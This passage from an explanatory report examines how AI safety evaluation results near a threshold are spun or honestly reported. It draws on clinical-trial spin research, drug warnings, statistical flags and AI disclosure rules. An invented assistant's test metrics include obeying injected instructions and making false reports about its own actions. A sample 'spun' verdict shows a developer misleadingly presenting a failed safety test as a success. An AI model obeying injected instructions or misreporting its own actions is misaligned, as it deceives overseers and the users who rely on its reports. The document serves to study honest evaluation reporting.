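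The check for changed thresholds is hard to apply to Anthropic's rewrite. The new policy appeared in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, when the company's tests could no longer cleanly rule out the next level of AI research capability. Outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would have dropped the pause commitment if its models had been far below that level, but they can at least debate the change on its merits because Anthropic published its reasons. Anthropic could show the effect of the change by stating what the previous version would have required for the first few models released under version 3.

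## Writing a verdict that states the miss

The invented company could report every number correctly and still leave readers thinking that the assistant passed. Medical researchers call this spin, meaning reporting that makes a result look more favourable than its preset criterion allows. They have counted how often it occurs in clinical trial reports and tested its effect on readers.

### How often trial reports play down a miss

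Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, started from 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and kept the 72 that had a clearly identified primary outcome with a P value of 0.05 or more. Two readers checked each report with a standard form. Anything that highlighted a benefit despite the miss, or distracted from it, counted as spin. Motive was not part of the definition, so it also covered researchers who sincerely believed in their treatment.

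The conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) had spin, and 17 of these discussed only how effective the treatment was. Spin also appeared in 13 titles (18%) and in the conclusions of 36 main texts (50%). It was most common in the abstracts, where it is especially harmful because many doctors read nothing else. A later review, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found a similar rate in heart trials that had missed their primary outcomes, with spin in 53 of 93 abstracts.

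Spin is more common when a trial misses its primary endpoint. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, reviewed 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. They found spin in 14 of the 22 trials that missed the primary endpoint and in 9 of the 46 that met it. Part of the gap comes from how spin is defined, since a trial that met its endpoint has less to play down. The most common form, found in 20 trials, was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". Twelve trials, including some of those 20, emphasised secondary outcomes.

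Commercial pressure doesn't explain all of this. In the myeloma trials, spin was more common in trials with only nonprofit funding (8 of 12) than in those with full or partial industry funding (14 of 54). The nonprofit trials had also missed their endpoints more often, and funding made no significant difference once Singstock and colleagues adjusted for that and other factors. Still, these figures are no reason to assume that academic or nonprofit testers of AI will describe a near miss with less spin than a developer would.

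Registering the outcome in advance isn't enough to prevent spin either. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* covers 78 acupuncture trials that missed their primary outcomes. Spin appeared in the abstract's conclusion in 13 of the 27 trials registered beforehand and 17 of the 26 unregistered trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### "Marginally significant"

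Spin often takes only a few words. In *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends* (2022), Otte, Vinkers and colleagues searched the full texts of about four fifths of the trials in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for 505 phrases that suggest a result just short of significance. At least one phrase appeared in 49,134 trials, or 8.65%, a share that stayed stable from 1990 to 2020. The most common were "marginally significant" (7,735 trials), "all but significant" (7,015) and "a nonsignificant trend" (3,442).

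Otte and colleagues also took a random sample of 29,000 phrases and looked for a P value directly after each one. They found 11,926 P values, of which 68% lay between 0.05 and 0.15. The median was 0.06.

This count doesn't measure spin, because "failed to reach statistical significance", the fourth most common phrase, fairly describes a miss, and Otte and colleagues could not tell whether a phrase referred to a primary outcome or a minor one. But the wording seems to have become less helpful over the 30 years. "Failed to reach statistical significance" and "not quite significant", which at least refer to a threshold, became rarer, while "a positive trend" and "a numerical trend" became more common.

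OpenAI's comment that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Section 5) resembles "did not quite reach statistical significance", which appeared in 379 trials. A writer who uses either phrase admits a miss but makes it sound small.

### What spin does to expert readers

Boutron and colleagues later tested the effect of spin in a randomised trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They collected real abstracts of cancer trials that had missed the primary outcome and had spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each one without the spin. Half of 300 clinicians read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one. All of them had run trials, written them up or reviewed grant applications, so they should have been hard to mislead.

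Clinicians who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35, P = 0.03). They were also more interested in reading the full article. Spin made no significant difference to how important they thought the study was or whether they wanted another trial.

The main result is itself a narrow pass, because the interval begins barely above zero. Under the model in Section 6, an identical repeat would have only slightly over a 50% chance of reaching significance. There was also little other evidence. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports on spin, and only two had examined its effect on readers. It is well established that spin is common, but less certain how much it changes people's judgement.

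AI evaluations may be more exposed to this problem than clinical trials. If a developer doesn't publish its threshold, readers can't check the verdict against it the way they can check a trial's conclusion against its registered outcome. Also, no journal editor reads a system card before it is published.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Many medical journals ask researchers to follow CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials that was revised in 2025. The 2010 edition already included an instruction to report every planned primary and secondary outcome, including those that were not significant or interesting. The myeloma trials all began enrolling patients in 2015 or later, so that instruction alone did not prevent spin.

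In *Strategies for Reporting of Primary and Secondary Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Pocock, Rossello and colleagues surveyed all 84 major heart trials that three leading medical journals published in 2019. The conclusions covered only the primary outcome in 60 of them, including all 20 trials in *JAMA* but only 40 of the 64 in the other two journals. Pocock and colleagues think this may reflect a policy at *JAMA*. If so, a rule that editors enforce works better than a guideline that authors apply themselves.

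Their own advice is less strict than *JAMA*'s practice. They want claims to be as strong as the evidence, with "some evidence" for a P value just below 0.05 and "strong evidence" only below 0.001. When a primary outcome combines several events, they want the report to show each event separately. They also suggest printing results in bold type if the trial's plan controlled the risk of a false positive, and in faint type otherwise. Readers could then see an interesting secondary result without mistaking it for the result of the trial.

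An AI developer can use most of this. It would report the results on the preset criteria first and put other findings in a section labelled as unplanned. The invented company would also say how many of its 23 harmful answers concerned grave harm. But faint type would be wrong for an unexpected sign of harm, which deserves attention even though nobody set a criterion for it (Section 6).

### Sentences fixed in advance

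A researcher can also commit to the wording before the results arrive. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) asked two language models to turn short verbal theories into programs, to test whether the two models' programs would be more alike if each theory was written as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. He sealed his plan with independent timestamps on August 4, 2026, before a public source of random numbers decided which versions would get which format.

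The plan specified what he could write for each outcome. If every criterion passed, he could print only two prepared statements. If the study ran properly but any criterion failed, he had to write that the hypothesis "was not supported", followed by every failed criterion and the estimates. If the study broke one of its own integrity rules, he had to call it invalid and draw no conclusion. He also ruled that an attractive chart, a subgroup or a near miss "cannot replace the registered verdict".

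Support required 108 passes, since each of two hypotheses had to meet 27 criteria under two methods of analysis. The study got 19. One attractive result was how much closer the two models' programs became under the labelled format. The plan required the distance between them to fall by at least 0.15 under both methods. For one hypothesis, it fell by 0.52 under the first method (P = 0.001) but only 0.07 under the second. Panossian reported both figures and kept the verdict, rather than building the abstract around the 0.52.

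He did not apply the rule on invalid runs as firmly. Part of the analysis for this same hypothesis had to run twice after a timeout, and his plan said that a run was invalid if anything in it ran more than once. Panossian argues, plausibly, that the fault occurred in a check of stored files, before the software had read any data, and that later checks found no damage. But he had fixed the rule so that nobody could decide afterwards whether such a fault was serious, and then he decided that this one wasn't. Calling the run valid also let him keep his one attractive result as a registered finding. He could have printed the prepared sentence about invalidity and put his argument next to it.

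This is an unreviewed preprint by one author, and with 89 failures it did not test whether the method holds up after a near miss. The idea is still cheap to copy. The invented company could add a sentence to each row of its table from Section 2:

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Sentence the company must print |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | The assistant met the limit, and the test shows that its true rate is below it. |
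| 12 to 20 | The assistant met the limit, but its true rate may be above it. |
| 21 to 28 | The assistant missed the limit, but its true rate may be at or below it. |
| 29 or more | The assistant missed the limit, and the test shows that its true rate is above it. |
| Any, if graders disagree on more than 10 answers | The test is invalid for the reason given, and the company draws no conclusion from it. |

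("Shows" here means at 95% confidence and for requests like those in the test.)

The second and third sentences are almost the same because 20 and 21 harmful answers are nearly the same result.

### The order of a verdict

The prepared sentence covers one criterion. A full verdict on a system has more to report, and the order matters because many readers stop early:

1. The overall outcome comes first, with the rule that produced it. "Did not pass; all four criteria were required" leaves no room for "three out of four".
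2. Next is the criterion that the system missed, by name.
3. The size of the miss follows, as a count, a rate, the threshold and an interval.
4. Narrow passes come before comfortable ones, and the verdict calls them narrow.
5. Then come retests and exceptions, including any run the company discarded, any waiver and any changed threshold. If there were none, the verdict says so, because silence could mean either.
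6. The decision comes last, with the job title of the person who took it.

The report needs to state the release decision separately from the test outcome because the two can differ. A company may release a model that failed under a waiver, or hold back one that passed. If the company writes only that it "determined the model was suitable for release", readers cannot tell whether the model met its criteria or someone excused a miss.

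### Two verdicts on the same assistant

Here is how the invented company might describe its result if it wanted to sound successful:

> The assistant performed strongly in our safety evaluation, meeting three of four targets. It made false reports about its own actions in only 1.25% of cases, less than half the permitted rate, and resisted injected instructions. It declined 97.7% of harmful requests, just short of our ambitious 98% target, but the difference was not statistically significant. We expect a larger test to confirm that it meets this target, and we will continue to monitor its performance.

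All the numbers are correct. A sound version reads differently:

> The assistant did not pass its safety evaluation, which required it to meet all four criteria. It answered 23 of 1,000 harmful requests (2.3%), above the limit of 2%. The 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 3.4%, so its true rate may be at or below the limit. It obeyed 4 of 500 injected instructions (0.8%, interval 0.3% to 2.0%), narrowly meeting the limit of 1%. It met the other two criteria: it refused 3.1% of harmless requests (interval 2.2% to 4.4%, limit 5%) and made false reports in 1.25% of cases (interval 0.5% to 2.9%, limit 3%). The intervals cover sampling error only. We ran each test once, granted no exception and changed no threshold. Our head of safety has decided not to release this version. We will test it on 5,000 new harmful requests, and it will pass that test if it gives at most 100 harmful answers. We will accept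 the result.

The first version opens with praise and a score of three out of four, which is not good news under the rule the company adopted. It then puts false reports first among the criteria, where the assistant did best relative to the limit. Singstock and colleagues found the same emphasis on secondary outcomes in 12 myeloma trials.

"Proved resistant to injected instructions" leaves out that the pass was narrow and that the interval extends to twice the limit. The sound version also gives the interval for false reports. Its upper end, 2.9%, is just inside the limit, which shows that this pass was less certain than "less than half the permitted rate" suggests.

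The spun version also reports the refusal rate instead of the rate of harmful answers. Refusing 97.7% of the time against a target of 98% looks like a trivial shortfall, but it means a harmful answer rate of 2.3%, which is 15% more than the 2% the company allowed. Calling the target "ambitious" invites readers to forgive the miss, and nobody would have used the word if the assistant had passed with 1%.

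"Not a statistically significant difference" is the most misleading phrase because it sounds rigorous. With 1,000 requests, the company could have written the same about any count up to 28. The test was too small to show that the assistant exceeded the limit, but the phrase makes this look like evidence that the assistant met it. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* classes the same mistake as spin when a trial fails to show that one drug is no worse than another and the trial report interprets this as equivalence.

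The prediction about a larger test has no support either. The rough calculation in Section 3 gives about a 25% chance that the assistant's true rate meets the limit. The sound version replaces the prediction with the size of the next test and the count that will pass, so the company can't choose them later.

Finally, the spun version never mentions a decision. "Continue to monitor" suggests a release without saying who approved it.

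### Whether a bare "fail" misleads too

The reverse mistake is also common. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) studied abstracts of trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found that authors often interpreted them poorly, for instance by treating a lack of evidence for a benefit as evidence of no benefit. An AI company that reports only "fail" encourages the same error. Readers can't tell whether the result was 2.3% or 23%, and some will conclude that tests have shown the assistant to be dangerous. A developer who expects that reaction has another reason to avoid the word "fail".

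A bare verdict can leave out a lot, as it did in CABANA, one of the heart trials surveyed by Pocock and colleagues. The trial compared catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue, with drugs as treatments for an irregular heartbeat. Its report concluded that ablation did not significantly reduce the primary outcome. But many patients in the drug group had ablation anyway, which could have hidden a real benefit. Pocock and colleagues suggest that the trial could not reach a robust conclusion about ablation, which is different from concluding that it doesn't work.

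But replacing "did not pass" with something gentler would not solve this. The assistant did not meet its criteria, and how likely it is to be harmful is a separate question, which the interval and the other results help to answer. The sound version above states the failure and then adds that the true rate may be within the limit.

Stating a miss also leaves the test's other findings available for use. PARAGON-HF tested a heart-failure drug, sacubitril-valsartan, in patients whose hearts still pumped a normal or nearly normal share of their blood. The primary outcome had a rate ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01, P = 0.06), and the abstract's conclusion reported only that the result was not significant. The body of the article suggested studying patients whose pumping was somewhat below normal, who had seemed to benefit more. The FDA later widened the drug's approved use on the basis of this trial,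 while noting that the benefit was clearest in those patients. Whether or not the FDA was right, the reported miss did not prevent it from considering the favourable evidence.

A bare "pass" on injected instructions would mislead readers just as much, though fewer people would complain about it. The full verdict avoids both problems, but it takes most of a page, and people who quote it may keep only one sentence. Section 11 covers this risk.

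## Keeping the warning attached when the result is quoted

The sound verdict in Section 10 takes up most of a page, but most people who quote it will keep only one number. If a customer repeats "2.3%" without the limit, listeners can't tell that the assistant failed. If a journalist rounds it to 2%, the assistant seems to have met the limit exactly. Neither has to intend to deceive. Testing laboratories, drug regulators, statistical offices and journals have all had to stop warnings from getting lost this way, and their rules differ mainly in how close to the result the warning must be.

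### Laboratory reports

A laboratory that follows ISO/IEC 17025 can't report only "pass". As ILAC quotes the standard, the laboratory must identify the results that the verdict covers, "which specifications, standard or parts thereof are met or not met", and the decision rule it applied. It may omit the rule only if the specification contains one. If measurement uncertainty affects whether an item meets a limit, the laboratory must also report the uncertainty, either in the same unit as the result or relative to it, for example as a percentage.

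For the container in Section 3 that burst at 495.2 kPa, a laboratory using simple acceptance would have to report a pass, along with the requirement of at least 490 kPa, the rule it used, and the uncertainty of 17.2 kPa. Anyone who sees the whole line can tell that the pass was narrow. If the customer hasn't asked for a verdict, UKAS lets the laboratory print the specification beside the result as a fact, provided it doesn't suggest that the item passed or failed.

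A note in the standard also says that a laboratory can add a statement that the report shall not be reproduced "except in full without approval of the laboratory", so that nobody takes parts out of context. The statement can't stop a customer from telling a buyer that the product passed, and there seems to be little evidence on how often customers obey it. Such a restriction would suit AI developers badly, because they publish evaluations for people to discuss, and a ban on excerpts would hinder critics at least as much as supporters.

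### Boxed warnings on drugs

The FDA regulates the summary of a drug's warning as well as the full text. Its labelling rules put the most serious risks in a box near the start of the prescribing information, under a heading in capitals that includes the word "WARNING". A summary at the top of the label must repeat the warning in no more than 20 lines and refer readers to the complete text. A generic drug must generally carry the same warning as the original.

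Advertisements that promote a drug's benefits must give a "fair balance" between those benefits and the risks. Reminder advertisements, which name a drug without describing what it does, may leave out the risks, but the FDA does not allow them for a drug with a boxed warning. A company that has no room for the warning therefore can't run the advertisement.

The evidence that boxed warnings change prescribing is mixed. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain conditions or took certain other medicines. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, and doctors received letters about it. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared the years before and after the change at three sites. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by two percentage points at each site, from 26% to 24%, 30% to 28%,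 and 60% to 58%. A longer list of dangerous combinations probably did little to help doctors who didn't check the label when prescribing.

Warnings about suicidal thoughts in young people on antidepressants had a much larger effect, perhaps too large. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) estimated that use among adolescents was 31% below its expected level two years later. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, the study's proxy for suicide attempts, were about 22% above the expected level. Critics disputed the proxy, and deaths by suicide did not change, so it is uncertain whether the warnings did harm. The press also covered the warnings heavily, so the study can't isolate the effect of the boxed warning itself.

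Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies in *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* and found that some warnings quickly changed what doctors did, while many had a delayed effect or none. People may still miss a warning attached to a product, or read more into it than the evidence supports.

### Marks inside a table cell

Keeping a warning attached is harder for statistical offices, because people often copy one cell from a table. Statistics Canada marks the estimate itself with a letter. An E beside the number means "use with caution", and an F in place of the number means "too unreliable to be published". Many of its surveys have based the letters on the coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate), giving an E for values between 16.6% and 33.3% and an F for higher values.

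The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) suppresses unreliable estimates and prints an asterisk in their place. Under its 2017 standards for proportions, it suppresses an estimate based on fewer than 30 people, or one whose 95% confidence interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. It generally prints an estimate whose interval is no more than 5 points wide. Between those widths, it suppresses the estimate if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate.

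Applied to the invented company's results, the two systems disagree completely:

| Measure | Result | Coefficient of variation | Statistics Canada's mark | NCHS | Does the interval contain the company's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2.3% | 21% | E | Print | Yes |
| Harmless requests refused | 3.1% | 18% | E | Print | No |
| Injected instructions obeyed | 0.8% | 50% | F | Print | Yes |
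| False reports of its own actions | 1.25% | 44% | F | Print | No |

Statistics Canada's rule would mark or remove all four numbers because each interval is wide relative to the estimate. The NCHS rule would print all four unmarked because each interval is narrow in percentage points. Neither rule uses the company's limits. An interval 1.7 points wide is precise enough for most health surveys, but it is little help in judging whether a rate is below 1%. A flag for a pass criterion should therefore depend on whether the interval contains the threshold, as in the last column.

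Suppressing the number would also be a mistake in a safety evaluation. If the company replaced its 0.8% with an F, outsiders could not see that the assistant had obeyed four injected instructions. The company should print the number with the mark beside it.

Statistics Canada also uses different symbols for an unreliable estimate and for data that are not available. Summaries of AI safety evaluations need the same distinction, since readers can easily mistake a blank for a good result. In a late 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" wherever a developer had published nothing about a risk. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got that entry for cyberattacks.

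### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts an article, it has to attach the warning after other people have already copied the result. Under international guidelines, medical journals should keep the retracted article available, label it clearly as retracted, and publish a notice that explains the reason. The notice and the article should link to each other. Under a 2024 recommendation from NISO, a US standards body for information services, the article's title should also begin with "RETRACTED:" in the records that databases share.

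Most authors who cite retracted papers don't mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The citing authors may not have known, since a notice on a journal's website doesn't change a file someone has already downloaded or a reference copied from another article.

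Putting the word in the title addresses part of this, because an author who copies the title copies the warning. Some reference managers now check a user's library against a database of retractions and display an alert. Both methods show authors the warning as they cite the paper, which is a good reason to expect them to work better than a separate notice. The 5.4% figure predates the NISO recommendation, so it doesn't measure whether they do.

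### What AI developers have to report

AI developers usually publish evaluation results in a system card, also called a model card or model report. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests has 28 criteria for such reports, and several concern near-threshold results. STREAM asks developers to report an uncertainty measure with each score, label the measure's confidence level, and state how many times they ran the test. For full credit on thresholds, a developer must state whether it set them before or after the test. It should also describe what evidence would have changed its conclusion. If a model is just below a danger threshold, the developer should say how long it expects models to stay below it.

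STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself. A human baseline in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count unless the developer repeats it, because otherwise important information could "slip through the cracks". The standard is voluntary and rates the reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models had taken versions of the same virology test. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report omitted the scores of human experts, which the other two included. None of the reports specified what evidence would have reversed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual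 tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a different overall verdict.

When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores to Gemini's six results, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original chart showed only that it was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. The three researchers helped write STREAM, and some of their ratings required judgement. All three reports predate the standard, and the researchers think reporting has improved over time, so the findings may not describe current practice.

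Omitting uncertainty is common elsewhere too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) looked at evaluations of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 reported results (75%) were single numbers with no measure of variability. People who quote such a result have no error range to include.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to disclose more about uncertainty to the EU's AI Office than to the public. They must report to the Office all evaluation results relevant to a model's systemic risks, explain how they scored the tests, compare the scores with human baselines where applicable, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. With the safety margins and conditions from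 Section 2, this would let a reader recognise most near-threshold results. However, signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Developers may also comply with the AI Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53 requires public reports, but with less detail. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must report its assessments of catastrophic risk from a new model, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the developer can put all this in a system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers who already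 do this would be deemed compliant.

California's law requires a developer's framework to describe its thresholds, but it doesn't require the developer to give an error range with a result or state how close the result was to a threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach in most respects and doesn't set a format for reporting uncertainty either. The EU does require such caveats, but they mostly go to a regulator, while the results made public under California's law can appear without them.

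One rule in SB 53 applies beyond the card. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This could cover a press release that reports a narrow failure as a pass, but it is less likely to cover one that reports a pass without saying it was narrow, because that statement is true.

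### Where the caveat drops out

A caveat can be lost within the card itself, between a detailed table and the summary. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting language models in high-stakes work, includes an example card for a system with an average score of 0.92. If the evaluators had required at least 0.80 on every dimension, the system would have failed on two, comparing methods and stating limitations. The card reports this beside the average and notes that nobody had set minimum scores in advance. It also prints the reliability figure next to the evaluators' interpretation, so that readers who disagree with them still have the number.

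Details of the test format get lost in the same way. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. It noted that it had used questions with a single correct answer, but did not explain what this meant for the comparison. After OpenAI's report, the test's designers published a recommendation to use a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who quoted "59%, no improvement" from OpenAI's report would have given the correct number but probably missed a real gain in capability.

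Leaderboards remove more, because they turn scores into ranks. Many gaps between neighbours may be noise (Section 1), but a plain list still puts one model above the other. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, set each model's rank by counting only the models that were statistically better than it. Two models with overlapping intervals could then share a rank, so the rank still reflected some of the uncertainty when people copied it.

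Many caveats disappear before a result reaches journalists. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied 462 press releases from British universities and the news stories that followed. 81% of the stories exaggerated a claim about causes when the release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that a developer should check its own announcement before blaming journalists for a missing caveat.

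No later step can restore the lost information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a theorem from information theory to show that relabelling or combining scores can't add evidence to a test, so a summary can at best preserve it. For very rare harms, a summary loses the most evidence by leaving out a lone failure. Suppose testers send 520 prompts to find out whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 10,000 or half that. A clean result is only about 3% more likely at the lower rate, but a single harmful answer is nearly twice as likely at the higher rate. A summary of such a test should mention the one failure, even if it looks like an outlier.

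### A flag in the same field as the number

The invented company's card, its website and any data file it publishes should all have the same entry for harmful requests:

> 2.3% MISSED (limit 2%, interval 1.5–3.4%, version 1.0)

The entry for injected instructions would be "0.8% NARROW (limit 1%, interval 0.3–2.0%, version 1.0)". The other two results would show their limits and intervals but no flag. In a data file, the flag should be part of the same text as the score, because someone will delete a separate flag column or leave it out of a chart. Combining them makes the scores slightly harder to sort, so the company can add a column of plain numbers for calculations, with a name such as "score_without_flag" that shows that the flag is missing.

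The company should also specify enough decimals for every published figure to show which side of the limit it is on. Both 2.3% and 1.6% round to 2%, so a rounded table could show a miss and a clear pass as the same result.

People will shorten the verdict, so the company should write the short version itself, as the FDA does for the summary on a drug label. "Failed: answered 2.3% of harmful requests, above its 2% limit" is short enough for a headline. In its own marketing, the company can then follow the FDA's rule on reminder advertisements and leave out any mention of the safety evaluation where the short version doesn't fit.

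A flag also needs an owner and a condition for removing it. The head of safety could hold that authority, since she isn't responsible for the launch date, and the evidence should be a test that the company planned in advance:

| Current flag | Test | Result | New flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISSED, harmful requests | 5,000 new requests | 80 or fewer harmful answers | None |
| | | 81 to 100 | NARROW |
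| | | More than 100 | MISSED |
| NARROW, injected instructions | 5,000 new attempts | 36 or fewer obeyed | None |
| | | 37 to 50 | NARROW |
| | | More than 50 | MISSED |

The limits of 80 and 36 are the highest counts at which the whole 95% interval lies below the threshold. Someone who thinks a flag is unfair can ask for the test, but can't remove the flag on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong since the launch.

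When the company changes the assistant, the new version should keep the flag until someone tests it. The entry for version 1.1 would be "not tested; version 1.0 MISSED at 2.3%". Passes should not carry over, because a change can make an assistant worse (Section 7). This treats good and bad results differently, but the company can end this at any time by testing the new version. The FDA similarly kept the warning on asthma inhalers that the new trials had not covered.

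The version number and date matter even when the flag doesn't change. For example, Anthropic published two different averages for Claude Opus 4.5 in one expert trial (Section 8). A reader who finds both needs to know whether Anthropic corrected the first, changed the grading or ran a new test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a report format that would help, because it includes an explanation of what a score means, which sources of uncertainty the evaluators considered and which they excluded.

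Old copies will remain in circulation, as they do for retracted papers. The company can give each result a permanent web page showing its current status and link to that page in the entry. That won't reach everyone who saved the file, but it lets a careful reader check.

### Warnings that people ignore

The obvious objection is that people stop noticing a warning they see constantly. Hospital software provides good evidence, because it records how doctors respond to each prescription alert. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Some of those decisions were right, since many alerts didn't apply to the patient, but a doctor who gets used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

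Grading alerts by severity seems to make doctors more likely to accept them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One displayed every alert in the same way, and its doctors accepted 34% of the most severe ones. The other graded alerts by severity, and its doctors accepted all of the most severe ones, but the software didn't let them override these. For moderate alerts, which they could still override, acceptance was 29% at the hospital with grades and 10% at the other. Other differences between the two hospitals may explain part of the gap.

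This supports using few, specific flags. Statistics Canada's rule would have marked all four of the company's results, and readers would soon have ignored the marks. The threshold rule flags two of the four and distinguishes a miss from a narrow pass. A developer that publishes two hundred scores should flag only those with a preset criterion and leave general remarks about the limits of testing in the text. The company can also copy the hospital's strongest measure and have its release software block any version marked MISSED unless someone enters a signed waiver.

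Small tests will still produce many flags on good systems. An assistant that really obeys 0.5% of injected instructions would get a flag about 92% of the time in a test with 500 attempts, because a single obeyed instruction is enough. It would almost never get one in a test with 5,000 attempts (Section 3). A company whose results carry many warnings can therefore remove most of the undeserved ones by running larger tests.
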